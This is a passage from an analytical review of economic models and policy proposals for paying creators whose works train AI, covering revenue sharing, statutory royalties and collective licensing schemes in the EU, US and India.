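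Dai and colleagues also show how far the curse of precision, in which better AI makes human work more alike, can limit the AI model. Old works gradually lose value, so the company has to keep buying new ones, including works by imitators who share the errors of its last model.

If the original creators have left and the company has an unlimited supply of imitators' work, the model's precision, K, can't rise above the level where:

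K = 1 ÷ [β²(σ² + λK)]

Here σ² measures how much the shared bias varies to begin with, and λ measures how much a better model adds to that variation. If β and σ² are both 1, the limit is 1 when imitators don't rely on AI at all (λ = 0) and 0.5 when λ is 2. More work from imitators can't raise the limit, because they all repeat the same error. This differs from model collapse because the company buys new human work throughout.

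In this version of the model, the company can't tell which works are original when it buys them, so it pays everyone the same price. That keeps the price from rising enough to bring original creators back when their work becomes scarce. Suppose nine imitators sell their work for every original creator, and the imitators' work has become almost worthless. The company has to pay ten people to get one useful contribution, so it would lose money at any price above a tenth of what the original work is worth. An expert who can earn more elsewhere won't accept that price.

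Dai and colleagues admit that original creators wouldn't leave if the company could pay them separately. Developers already do this to some extent when they license a particular newspaper or a publisher's list, so the problem is probably worse for text that they buy in bulk from large websites. The company in the model also cares only about its immediate profit. A company that planned further ahead would have a reason to pay original creators more before they left.

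### Bargaining through an intermediary

A higher price per unit would lead creators to work harder, but in the table a price of $100 leaves the company with no profit. If running the scheme also cost money, the company would do better to stay out. Dai and colleagues therefore propose an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together and uses a two-part tariff like Coase's delivery charge, made up of a price per unit of effort and a fixed sum.

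Suppose the intermediary costs $25 to run. Without it, the company would earn $250 and the creator $125, so neither will accept less. The best amount of effort produces a total profit of $500. Subtracting the $25 cost and the $375 they could earn without the intermediary leaves $100 to divide. If they split it equally, the company should earn $300 and the creator $175.

| | Payment for 10 units at $100 | Fixed adjustment | Final amount |
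|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays | $1,000 | −$300 | $700 |
| Creator receives | $1,000 | −$325 | $675 |

The intermediary keeps the remaining $25. The creator spends $500 on effort and makes a profit of $175, and the company keeps $300 of its $1,000 revenue. The deduction is the same however hard the creator works, so the creator still gets $100 for the tenth unit, which makes that unit worth doing.

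The AI company could offer a contract like this itself, but it would set the deduction high enough to keep the whole gain. Creators would also have to trust the company to pay the promised price after they had accepted the deduction. An intermediary that represents many creators can bargain for a share of the gain. It divides that share according to how much each creator adds to the total, so original creators, who add the most, receive the most.

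In the model, the intermediary knows how much effort each creator makes, what that effort costs, how original the work is, and what everyone could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and present the scheme as a benchmark. Real creators would have a reason to exaggerate their costs and originality, and nobody can yet measure the contribution of a single novel well enough to check their claims. An intermediary could negotiate a better total payment more easily than it could work out the right price for each creator. In the United States, it would probably also need an exemption from antitrust law, which generally stops competitors from setting prices together.

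### When the buyer also sells the creators' work

The AI company in that model buys works but doesn't sell them to the public. The platform that Luo and colleagues model does both. Sharing its AI revenue leads it to price the weaker creator out of sales, and one of their examples shows that the effects can be large.

We can call the two creators Hanna and Lea. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line, with Lea's style at one end and Hanna's at the other. Hanna's pictures are worth $70 to a customer whose taste matches her style exactly, and Lea's are worth $40 to a customer whose taste matches hers. Each value falls by $100 over the full length of the line as tastes move away from the creator's style. The platform's AI system, trained on both creators' pictures, makes pictures that match every customer's taste exactly and are worth $55.

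The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator gets 30 percent of the revenue from her own sales. It costs Lea about $520 to keep her pictures on the platform, and it costs Hanna about $900. If revenue sharing applies, the creators also split 30 percent of the AI revenue equally. The table converts the example into dollars for 1,000 customers.

| | No revenue sharing | Revenue sharing |
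|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | about $35 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $55 | $55 |
| Customers who buy from Lea | 49 | 0 |
| Customers who buy from Hanna | 349 | 75 |
| Customers who buy AI pictures | 602 | 925 |
| Lea's profit | $0 | $7,100 |
| Hanna's profit | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Platform's profit | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Consumer surplus | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total value after costs | $51,900 | $54,400 |

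Without revenue sharing, Lea sells 49 pictures at about $35, and her 30 percent of those sales comes to about $520, just enough to keep her on the platform. At $40 she would sell none. If she left and took her data with her, the value of an AI picture would fall from $55 to $35, and customers whose tastes are far from Hanna's style would also need more effort to get the AI pictures they want.

With revenue sharing, AI pictures bring in about $50,900, and Lea's share of about $7,600 covers her costs even if she sells no pictures. The platform can then charge $62.50 for creators' pictures. Nobody is willing to pay that much for one of Lea's, and most of Hanna's customers switch to AI as well.

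Customers lose because the platform charges exactly what an AI picture is worth to them. People who used to get a bargain on one of Hanna's pictures now either pay $62.50 for one or buy an AI picture that leaves them with no surplus.

In this example, the platform earns less with revenue sharing, so it wouldn't choose it unless the law required it. But if creators' costs doubled, the platform would have to cut the price of creators' pictures further to keep Lea, and its profit without revenue sharing would fall to about $35,300. It would then prefer to share the AI revenue and earn $38,900.

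Under revenue sharing, the platform replaces even more human work as the AI system improves. Once an AI picture is worth at least $70, which is what Hanna's picture is worth to her ideal customer, the platform stops selling either creator's pictures. Both creators then earn money only by supplying training data, and they earn more as the AI system gets better. Without revenue sharing, a better AI system raises the price of AI pictures but doesn't change the creators' sales.

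Dividing the AI revenue by quality instead of equally would give Lea about $5,550 and Hanna about $9,700, but prices would stay the same, so Lea still wouldn't sell any pictures. In this example, she would start selling again only if using the AI system took customers more than about $36 worth of effort per picture.

### How far does this result apply?

The result depends on the platform controlling the price of human pictures. If Lea and Hanna could also sell through another site for $35, few customers would pay $62.50 on the first one. Competition would protect some of their sales even if the first platform shared its AI revenue. The developer of a general chatbot usually has even less control. OpenAI may train on a novel, but it doesn't set the book's price, so it can't raise it to steer readers towards ChatGPT. Shutterstock and Adobe Stock are much closer to the model because they sell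 both human and AI pictures.

Lea also has to be able to withdraw her data. This is realistic if a training licence expires or if the platform constantly needs new pictures. But if the platform has permanent rights to its existing pictures, Luo and colleagues note that it has less to lose when a creator leaves. It then has little reason to keep prices low for her sake. It might push her out even without revenue sharing, and she would get nothing. In that case, payment would give her income without causing her lost sales.

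For the same reason, the finding is a weak argument against paying creators in general, but a stronger one against judging a scheme only by creators' incomes, because Lea is much better off while her customers and her photography career are not.

Chaimanowong reaches a more hopeful result for a platform that earns money from engagement with creators' posts. Such a platform therefore loses money when AI content crowds out niche work. It can encourage more valuable human work and raise its own profit by paying selected creators extra, even if it can't tell which works are human. The platform doesn't sell its own AI pictures, so it has no reason to price human work out of the market.

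### Do licensing deals favour the largest companies?

The number of buyers also depends on the cost of getting a licence. Peukert argues that licensing involves fixed costs that large AI companies can bear more easily than small ones. Companies have to negotiate each contract, fit the material into their systems and deal with audits. If each deal costs $200,000 to arrange, 100 deals cost $20 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but all of it for a start-up that takes in $20 million.

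Exclusive deals can shut out small developers. Suppose a news archive is worth $30 million to a large developer if its three small rivals can use it too, and $4 million to each rival. The publisher could earn at most $42 million by selling to all four. If the large developer would pay $45 million for exclusive access, because it would win customers from the others, the publisher earns more by refusing the small ones. Peukert adds that discounts or early access for favoured buyers can have a similar effect.

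Large rightsholders such as media groups benefit too, because unlike most independent journalists, they can afford lawyers and have enough material to interest OpenAI. Peukert expects "dual consolidation", with fewer AI companies and fewer major publishers. With fewer AI companies competing for content, licence fees would fall. Strong individual rights could therefore help create the kind of powerful buyer that Dai and colleagues assume.

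Peukert is predicting where the market will go, and he offers little direct evidence that licensing has already driven developers out of it. He proposes a licence set by law, with the same terms for every developer. He discloses that he belongs to two German collective management organisations, VG WORT and GEMA.

Stratton also answers the objection that licensing is impossible at the scale AI needs. For professional writing, the number of deals is manageable. The Association of American Publishers has about 110 members, and a licence from one publisher might cover more than 100,000 titles. By comparison, Books3, a pirated collection that several developers reportedly used, contained about 190,000 books. Developers can also use middlemen. Dow Jones has made agreements about AI use with nearly 4,000 news publishers, and start-ups such as Created by Humans aim to arrange licences for smaller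 AI companies.

These figures are good evidence that a rich developer could license a large library of books, but weaker evidence that smaller competitors could. Stratton quotes the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the U.S. Copyright Office that a multibillion-dollar company might be able to afford licences but that start-ups would be "shut out of the development race entirely". Anthropic told the office that only companies with the most resources could manage it. Stratton treats these statements as admissions that licences are affordable, and dismisses the companies' concern for start-ups as unconvincing. The companies had an interest in arguing against licensing, but Peukert makes the same point about fixed costs.

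Stratton also quotes Meta's claim that training data is "highly substitutable", meaning that a model performs just as well without any one work. Stratton takes this to show that developers can do without owners who refuse to sell. But it also means that an author who bargains alone can expect to be paid very little, while a publisher with 100,000 titles is in a much better position.

The web is harder to license than books. Stratton cites a study of three collections of web text in which 15 large news and media groups accounted for only about 10 to 13 percent of the links. Much of the rest of the web is blog posts, product reviews and forum comments by people who have never licensed anything. Stratton deliberately leaves this material out of the argument and accepts that some of it may need a different kind of licence.

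## How high should a compulsory royalty be?

A statutory licence would let developers train on any work without the rightsholder's permission, so nobody would have to negotiate, but an official body would have to set the price. In the European Parliament study, Peukert uses an economic model to work out what that price should be. In the model, AI companies pay a share of their revenue into a pool that pays for new creative work.

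### Keeping the stock fresh

In the model, an AI product is worth more when developers can use more of the existing stock of works, and worth less when too few new works replace those that go out of date:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

Here A is the most that any user would pay for the product, D is the stock of works, and σ is the share of that stock that developers may use. The term μ is the number of new works divided by the number it takes to keep the stock up to date, and it can't exceed 1. The exponent γ measures how much coverage matters, and m measures how much freshness matters.

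Suppose a stock of 1,000 works loses 2 percent of its value each year, so replacing the lost value takes 20 new works a year. If people create only 15, μ is 0.75. With m at 0.5, A falls to about 87 percent of its full value.

The royalty, r, is a share of AI revenue. It affects the price and the number of users:

price = A × (1 − κ) ÷ (1 − κr)

quantity = (A ÷ B) × κ(1 − r) ÷ (1 − κr)

B measures how quickly the price has to fall to attract more users. κ (kappa) measures competition between AI companies. As κ approaches 1, the price without a royalty approaches zero. If administration uses up a share τ of the royalties, the pool for creators is:

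pool = (1 − τ) × r × price × quantity

The pool pays for new works until μ reaches 1, when the stock is fully fresh. Until then, each extra dollar in the pool makes AI more useful to everyone who uses it. After that, a higher royalty raises the price, drives away some users and adds to administrative costs without improving the AI product. The best royalty is therefore the lowest one that keeps μ at 1.

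### Who would pay?

Set A and B to 1 and κ to 0.9, and suppose AI companies have to pay a 10 percent royalty.

| | No royalty | 10% royalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.1000 | 0.1099 | +0.0099 |
| Quantity | 0.9000 | 0.8901 | −0.0099 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.4050 | 0.3961 | −0.0089 |
| Revenue AI companies keep | 0.0900 | 0.0880 | −0.0020 |
| Royalties | 0 | 0.0098 | +0.0098 |
| Total | 0.4950 | 0.4940 | −0.0010 |

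Consumers and AI companies together lose about 0.0108 and the royalty raises 0.0098, so about 0.001 is deadweight loss. Consumers bear roughly four fifths of the burden. If administration takes a tenth of the royalties, creators receive about 0.0088.

The table leaves out the benefit of new works. Consumers would be better off than before the royalty if those works raised A by more than about 1.1 percent.

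The result depends on competition. If κ is 0.5, the price is the one a monopolist would choose. The waste caused by the same royalty would then be more than half the revenue it raised, and AI companies would bear two thirds of the burden. Peukert therefore wants competition authorities to be active in the AI market if governments adopt the licence.

The division of the burden is partly an assumption. The formulas omit computing costs, and without them a royalty on revenue would normally leave the price unchanged, as with the research tool. The assumption makes more sense in a competitive market where prices stay close to computing costs, so companies have to pass the royalty on. But in such a market, most of the revenue that companies keep in the model would go to computing rather than profit.

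### How the five rules compare

Peukert put data, mostly from the United States, into the model and compared several rules. Total value equals the gains to consumers, AI companies and creators, minus the costs of creating the extra works and running the system.

| Rule | Total value per year | Creators' income after costs | Royalty as a share of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | $98.8 billion | $0.003 billion | about 51% |
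| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion | about 97% |
| Free training, no payment | $79.8 billion | none | none |
| Free training unless the owner opts out, no payment | $73.9 billion | none | none |
| Market that is best for creators | $63.6 billion | $43.0 billion | about 99% |

Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion and spend nearly all of it making the additional works, which leaves them $3 million. Consumers get $96.7 billion of the total. In the licensing market they get $54.9 billion, because creators charge far more than it takes to sustain the flow of works and AI companies pass most of the cost on to consumers.

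The study describes the best royalty as "modest", but its figures imply that it is about half of AI revenue. Administration costs $243 million, a tenth of the royalties, so royalties must be about $2.4 billion, while AI companies keep $2.3 billion. By the model's formulas, a royalty that high would double the price of AI but reduce use by only just over 1 percent. That is hard to believe of a product that many people use for free. The demand estimates come from an experiment that offered people money to give up AI, and many people would want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

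The published totals also appear to subtract the cost of administration twice. In the licensing market, consumers gain $54.9 billion, AI companies $1.3 billion and creators $32.2 billion, for a sum of $88.4 billion. The creators' figure already excludes $3.8 billion of administrative costs, yet the published total is $3.8 billion below that sum. Correcting this reduces the statutory licence's lead over the licensing market from about $14 billion to about $11 billion and does not change the ranking of the five rules.

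Peukert warns that the numbers illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. Peukert's online version lets anyone change the assumptions, some of which strongly affect the results.

### Is the licensing market realistic?

Peukert argues that in a licensing market, high transaction costs would leave developers with incomplete training data. Peukert cites evidence that about 13 percent of in-copyright books in the EU are orphan works and that clearing rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising a work.

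In the simulation, however, the licensing market does badly because the royalty is too high, not because too few rightsholders take part. The study estimates their reluctance to opt in from an image dataset where opting in was unpaid and only about 7 in 10,000 had done so. By its formula, a royalty of 3 percent would persuade 99 percent of rightsholders to opt in, and at 97 percent practically all of them do.

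Real markets look very different from the simulated one. The study counts at least $300 million in licensing deals by September 2025, a small fraction of AI revenue. Dai and colleagues expect the opposite problem, that a powerful buyer will pay creators too little. If a market settled on the same 51 percent royalty, the model would produce almost the same result as it does for the statutory licence. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against licensing markets, although finding millions of rightsholders would still be difficult in practice.

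Many authors may also be unwilling to sell. The European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations, says that more than half of the authors in its surveys claim the right to refuse any use under any condition, and only about 15 percent are ready to license their work. Its members have an interest in the outcome, but the gap between 15 and 99 percent is very large.

### How much data do opt-outs remove?

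Free training with an opt-out resembles the EU's current rule. In the model, it is worse than free training without an opt-out, because opting out removes works from the stock and raises no money for new ones.

About 2 percent of the rightsholders in the same image dataset had opted out. Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so losing 2 percent of works would reduce A by almost 6 percent. Peukert reasons that a few large owners, such as stock photography websites, account for most opt-outs, so some kinds of picture could almost disappear from the training data.

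That concern is reasonable, but 2.88 is probably too high for most uses. It comes from how the images in the dataset cluster by subject, not from how much worse an AI product gets without some of them. The study itself reviews evidence that additional data improves AI by less and less. If A rose with the square root of the amount of data, losing 2 percent of works would reduce A by only 1 percent.

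The model also leaves out payments for works whose owners have opted out. In practice, an opt-out can lead to a negotiation. Bitkom (2026), a German technology industry association, argues that voluntary licensing is growing because of the EU's rule. Such deals would restore some of the missing data and bring in some money, so the simulation probably makes the opt-out rule look worse than it is.

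### Would the money produce enough new work?

In the model, training without payment loses about $19 billion a year compared with the statutory licence, because it is assumed to reduce the flow of new works by 21.4 percent. The 21.4 percent comes from the Unsplash study, whose photographers gave their pictures away and may have kept taking pictures but stopped sharing them.

With m at 0.5, A depends on the square root of μ. Total value depends on the square of A, so a 21.4 percent fall in new work reduces the total value of AI by the same percentage, from about $101.5 billion to $79.8 billion. Peukert chose 0.5 by judgment and acknowledges that m is difficult to estimate. If m were below about 0.05, free training would do better than the statutory licence.

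One value of m can't describe every kind of work. News goes out of date quickly, but the study reports that language models trained on pre-2020 text were still useful for general tasks in 2025. News also reaches users largely through retrieval, which publishers can license separately. The study acknowledges that better algorithms might make models less dependent on fresh training data.

The cost of the missing works is even less certain. The study assumes that a new work costs $1.64, based on an estimate for recorded songs. That seems far too low for a professional recording. The study sets the stock at about 404 works, the same number as the most anyone would pay for AI in dollars. Replacing 1.5 percent of the stock takes about six new works, so a 21.4 percent shortfall is about 1.3 works. Those would cost a little over $2, which the simulation apparently treats as a little over $2 billion.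 The 1.5 percent is also a monthly rate, while the other figures are annual.

The 51 percent royalty depends directly on the $2.2 billion figure, which isn't an estimate of the cost of restoring the missing books, photographs and news reports.

In the model, the whole pool also goes to works that people wouldn't otherwise create, but a real licensing body can't tell which works those are. If it paid $1.64 for every new work, including the 78.6 percent that people would have created anyway, it would need almost five times as much money. Some creators might need only a small top-up to their other income, which would reduce the cost. But publishers and record labels might keep part of the money, as the study points out, and the royalty would then have to be higher for creators to receive the same amount.

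### What current AI revenue does to the rate

The study mentions an estimate of $7 billion for the AI industry's annual revenue, but it fits the model to only $2.25 billion. It calculates the smaller figure by taking OpenAI's reported global revenue of $12 billion, attributing 15 percent of it to the United States, and dividing by ChatGPT's estimated market share of 80 percent.

Those figures are far out of date. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of that came from the United States, Anthropic's American revenue for the quarter would be about two and a half times the model's figure for the whole American industry in a year.

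When revenue grows, a smaller share of it raises the same amount. The following table shows the results of the model's formulas when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Royalty needed to sustain the flow |
|---|---|
| As in the study | about 51% |
| AI revenue of $7 billion | about 26% |
| AI revenue of $22.5 billion | about 10% |
| Missing works cost a tenth as much | about 9% |
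| Every new work receives the same payment | about 84% |

The last royalty would be very high, but the statutory licence would still rank first in the model, with a total value of about $98 billion. Most of the extra money would move from consumers to creators, which doesn't change total value. The ranking of the rules is therefore more reliable than the royalty rate, at least if fresh work is as valuable as the model assumes.

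A regulator couldn't safely choose 10 percent just because AI revenue has grown, because better AI may also discourage more people from creating or reduce the cost of new works. Revenue alone also doesn't determine how much a company can pay. According to Fortune, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so it would have to raise prices, cut spending or borrow to pay even a small royalty.

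The numbers are also American, although the study's recommendations are for the EU. In the six EU countries for which it has data, people value a range of digital services at 64 percent of the American level on average, from 26 percent in Romania to 82 percent in Belgium.

### How much would administration cost?

The study assumes that administration takes 10 percent of royalties. Peukert looked for the accounts of 163 European collective management organisations and found usable figures for 19, which spent an average of 10.1 percent on administration. Most of the 19 were large music or text organisations in Western Europe, and there was little information about photography, film or press organisations.

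A higher figure for administration wouldn't change the ranking by itself. At 30 percent, administration would cost about $0.9 billion a year instead of $0.2 billion, which is small compared with the $19 billion advantage over free training.

A more serious concern is that the money might not reach the people whose decisions it is supposed to change. Sag argues that a licensing body with no record of which works influenced a model would have to divide its money among everyone with writing in the training data. Most payments would then be too small to be worth sending. A licensing body that paid only large publishers could have low administrative costs but do nothing for a freelance photographer who has stopped uploading photos.

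### Is it safer to set the rate too high?

Peukert advises regulators to err slightly on the high side. Peukert calls the harm from too high a rate "second order", meaning that it grows with the square of the error, so it is tiny for small errors. Too low a rate does harm in direct proportion to the error, because it leaves new works without funding.

The advice is sensible, but the reason given for it is wrong. Harm grows with the square of the error near the top of a smooth curve, where the slope is zero, but the best royalty in this model is at a corner. Total value rises steeply until the flow is fully funded, then immediately starts to fall.

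In the example with A and B at 1, suppose that a 10 percent royalty is just enough to sustain the flow. Raising it to 15 percent would cause a loss of about 0.0012 from reduced use and added administration, and raising it to 20 percent would cause a loss of about 0.0026. Doubling the error from 5 to 10 percentage points therefore roughly doubles the harm, whereas the harm would quadruple if the study were right.

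In the main simulation, setting the royalty slightly too high does much less damage than setting it slightly too low. A royalty 5 percentage points above 51 percent would reduce total value by about $70 million a year, while one 5 points below would reduce it by more than $3 billion. Consumers would lose about $500 million from the higher rate, but most of that would go to creators. A rate that is far too high does more damage, as the licensing market's 97 percent royalty shows.

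This difference disappears if creators don't respond to the money or if AI doesn't need much new work. In either case, a low royalty would do little harm and a high one would make AI more expensive. A regulator could reduce the risk by starting with a rate based on the best available evidence, then checking whether the number of new works changes. The study recommends regular reviews and better data on how often companies retrain their models and where royalties go.

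### Payment for past works

The royalty in this model is meant to support the creation of new works, so the model does not account for whether creators deserve payment for works that developers have already used. Peukert suggests that governments could even apply the licence only to future works and leave disputes about existing ones to the courts.

But today's new works soon become part of the stock. An author who writes a novel in 2027 might expect to earn royalties on it until 2040. If a government decided in 2030 that the novel was an old work and stopped the payments, consumers would save money, but authors would be less likely to trust the next promise. A licence meant to encourage new work therefore has to keep paying creators for some time after they produce it.

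Total value also weights a dollar equally whether it goes to a consumer or a creator. After the correction for administration, the licensing market gives creators $32.2 billion and everyone else $56.2 billion, while the statutory licence gives almost all of its $99 billion to people other than creators. The two rules would have equal value if a dollar for creators counted as much as about $1.33 for everyone else. Someone who thinks developers wronged creators by using their work without permission could reasonably choose a weight that high.

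The model omits other losses. Drexl (2026), in *EU Copyright Reform*, warns that driving professional creators out of the market could have serious consequences for democracy. An investigation that exposes corruption can benefit people who never read it or use an AI product trained on it. Such benefits would justify more support for journalism than the model suggests, though a subsidy might provide it more directly than a royalty on AI.

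### Objections from both sides

Most published criticism of the proposal concerns control and legality rather than the calculations. Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework* notes that the study largely leaves out the legal limits on changing EU copyright.

According to Complete Music Update's *EU report says statutory licensing is the best way to balance copyright* (2025), neither AI companies nor copyright owners want a statutory licence. Record labels fear that a regulated rate would be lower than one they could negotiate. Smaller labels and individual musicians might gain from a statutory licence, though, because the largest companies may take most of the money from private deals. In comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, technology companies said that training shouldn't require a licence and that a statutory one would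 be unworkable and yield only "meager royalty payments".

The European Parliament, which commissioned the study, has also taken a different position. In its non-binding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), it says that rightsholders must remain free to decide whether to license their works and at what price. It opposes a global licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment, and asks the European Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses. Lacourt (2026), in *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, reports that the resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

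Peukert answers that a rightsholder who refuses ignores the loss to everyone who uses AI, and that strong bargaining power for rightsholders reduces total value. In the simulation, the market that is best for creators is worth $35 billion a year less than the statutory licence. The economic argument is strong if creators mainly want money, but it doesn't address authors who refuse at any price, because the model treats their objection as a cost that a small royalty can outweigh.

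On the other side of the debate, *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, favours opt-outs. It estimates that unrestricted training could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035, and that an opt-out rule would preserve €942 billion of this compared with a rule that requires permission for every work. Biga also argues that early compulsory fees could stifle the industry that is supposed to pay them.

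Both studies find that opt-outs have an economic cost, but they measure different things. GDP leaves out most of the benefit people get from free or cheap AI products, while Peukert leaves out most of AI's effect on investment and research. Evidence from other countries suggests that access to data helps modestly. Countries whose laws allow text and data mining have had about 0.5 percent faster growth in research output, patents and new companies, though other differences between the countries may explain part of that.

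The European Commission asked for views on AI and copyright in a consultation that closed on November 3, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Open Future's contribution proposes a compulsory payment based on the revenue that companies earn from selling access to AI models in the EU, wherever they trained the models. Part of the money would go to libraries, archives and other organisations that maintain public collections. If these organisations received a fifth of the money, the royalty would have to raise 25 percent more to pay creators as much as if they received all of it.

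## How would collective schemes collect and divide the money?

Once a regulator or a negotiation has set a royalty, someone has to collect it, decide which works it pays for and find the people who made them. Collective management organisations have done this for decades with music and photocopying. Their legal powers vary by country and determine what happens to the many creators who never join.

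### Four legal designs

*Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025) describes the types of collective scheme in use for books, journals and pictures. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris both work for the international federation of organisations that license copying, so they have an interest in promoting collective licences.

Under a voluntary collective licence, rightsholders authorise an organisation to license their works to users. In 1973, for example, a Swedish organisation agreed a licence with the education ministry for photocopying in schools and universities. A voluntary licence covers only the works of rightsholders who have joined the organisation. An author who hasn't joined gets nothing, and anyone who copies her book still needs her permission unless the law makes an exception.

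An extended collective licence starts with the same kind of contract, but the law extends it to similar works by non-members. The Nordic countries introduced it first. The organisation must already represent a substantial number of the rightsholders in its field and must pay non-members on the same terms as members. Non-members can usually opt out.

A statutory licence lets people use a work without asking and gives the rightsholder a claim to payment, called a statutory remuneration claim, which an organisation collects. In Switzerland, schools, libraries and businesses can copy under such a licence. The national organisation negotiates the rates with groups of users, and a federal commission approves them.

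France has an intermediate arrangement for photocopying. Authors can claim payment only through an organisation that the culture ministry has approved. Individual authors can't refuse a user, but the organisation can, whereas under a statutory licence it couldn't.

A levy is a charge on a product that people can use for copying, such as a photocopier or a phone. The manufacturer or importer pays it on every unit.

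| Design | What triggers payment | Base | Who may refuse | Who distributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | A user signs a contract | Whatever the contract says, such as a fee per employee | Any rightsholder, by not joining | The organisation, to its members |
| Extended collective licence | A user signs a contract, which the law extends to non-members | Whatever the contract says | Usually any rightsholder, by opting out | The organisation, to members and non-members |
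| Statutory remuneration claim | A use that the law permits | A regulated or negotiated rate | No rightsholder | One or more approved organisations |
| Levy | The sale of a listed product | Units sold, price or revenue | No rightsholder | A collective organisation or public fund |

The last two designs overlap when the product is an AI model. A charge on AI revenue could give each rightsholder a legal claim to a share, or it could go into a cultural fund that has no obligation to pay any particular author.

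### Voluntary licences for AI

Several organisations already offer licences for AI. In September 2024, GEMA proposed to charge AI music companies 30 percent of their net income, plus further payments when people use the generated music elsewhere. A year later, the Swedish music organisation STIM announced what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*.

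For text, Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has created a licence that covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval. Other licences are narrower. Gervais and Finlay (2026) explain in *Collective Management* that the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States has added AI to its annual business licences, so companies can use articles in their internal AI systems. Australia's Copyright Agency lets its business customers put news articles into prompts and share the results with colleagues. A company that wants to train a public chatbot needs much broader permission than either licence gives.

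Few developers in Europe have taken up such licences. A 2025 questionnaire by the Council of the EU, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, found that collective licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU". Small creators often don't know about the schemes or have no time to join. An organisation with an incomplete catalogue has little bargaining power against a company that can license directly from the largest publishers.

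A developer may not see much point in paying for a licence that still leaves it exposed to large damages. If a licence covers 95 percent of the ten million works in a training set, the developer has no permission for the other 500,000. At the American minimum of $750 per infringed work, those could cost $375 million if a court found that training on them was unlawful and all of them qualified for damages. An extended licence would remove most of the risk, because it would cover every non-member who hadn't opted out.

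The developers of the Dutch language model GPT-NL use only licensed material and voluntarily share money with rightsholders under contract. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes this as a levy created by contract. But no one has to sign such a contract, and the companies with the most revenue to share have the least reason to do so.

### Is there too much text to license?

The economic case for collective licences is that they replace many small negotiations. If 1,000 publishers each make a deal with 20 developers, they need 20,000 contracts. If each publisher and developer instead signs one contract with a collective organisation, they need 1,020. At $5,000 per contract, the total cost falls from $100 million to $5.1 million.

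Gervais and Finlay, in a paper published by the Copyright Clearance Center, argue that direct deals suit valuable works with a limited, well-defined use, such as the film rights to a novel. A collective licence works better where negotiating would cost more than the use is worth. Without a collective licence, people in that position either give up uses that both sides would have welcomed or use the work without paying.

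Split ownership makes separate negotiations harder still. A single recording can involve songwriters, performers, a music publisher and a record label, often in different countries. If a recording has five owners, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a licence, the chance that all five agree is 59 percent. An organisation that all five have authorised in advance avoids this problem.

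A voluntary organisation can't get authority to license a work if nobody can find its owner. Peukert reports that 13 percent of books in the EU are such orphan works, and at that rate ten million books would include 1.3 million of them. Extended and statutory licences let developers use these works first and leave the costly search for owners until there is money to pay out.

Sag thinks that neither separate deals nor a collective licence would work for the largest language models. The large owners worth negotiating with don't have enough material. At its usual rate of output, the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.

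Pooling rights in one organisation would bring in small owners too. But Sag objects that the organisation couldn't trace which works influenced an answer, whereas music organisations can pay songwriters according to broadcasts and performances. He expects it to pay the large rightsholders that already have deals and almost nobody else, which would make it more like a tax, or the medieval sale of indulgences, than a royalty.

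The two sides are partly discussing different collections of text. Stratton's evidence covers professionally published works, while Sag considers everything a leading model needs, including the web. No organisation represents a substantial share of the people who write product reviews and forum comments, so even an extended licence would be hard to justify for their writing.

Sag's point about tracing is a stronger objection to how an organisation would divide its money than to its ability to grant permission. Organisations that license photocopying have never known exactly which pages people copy. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris report that users in Botswana pay a fee per student or employee, and institutions in Tanzania pay a lump sum based on their size. These fees work because a school wants legal permission for everything its teachers might copy. An AI company could want the same kind of permission,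 even if nobody can tell which works improved its chatbot.

The drawback of such a licence is that it gives authors little guidance about what to write next. Gervais and Finlay accept that organisations will need better rights databases and new ways to allocate payments for AI use. A single contract would probably bring the savings they describe, but the resulting payments would probably reflect each author's contribution only loosely, as Sag argues.

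### Proposals for compulsory payment

India has one of the most detailed government proposals. A committee of its industry department published the first part of a working paper in December 2025. The committee rejected both free training, which technology companies wanted, and voluntary licensing, which creators preferred, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

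Under a proposal in India, developers would receive a licence to train on any work they can lawfully access, such as a book they have bought or a public web page. Owners couldn't opt out, according to Mondaq's *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training*. Developers would owe royalties only when they commercialised an AI product. AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface* reports that a government-appointed committee would set the rates and courts could review them. A non-profit organisation would collect the money for both members and non-members, according to LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025).

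This plan has made little progress since. The government had promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had yet to prepare it. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the Delhi High Court held that developing language models would become uneconomic if training required licences from many sources. That is a good argument against thousands of separate licences, but a single licence with a single payment would avoid most of the cost that worried the court.

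Open Future's November 2026 plan for a payment based on EU revenue involves a similar exchange. Companies would pay into one fund, and rightsholders could no longer opt their publicly available works out of training. Research would be exempt, and so would releasing a model under an open-source licence, until somebody sold access to it.

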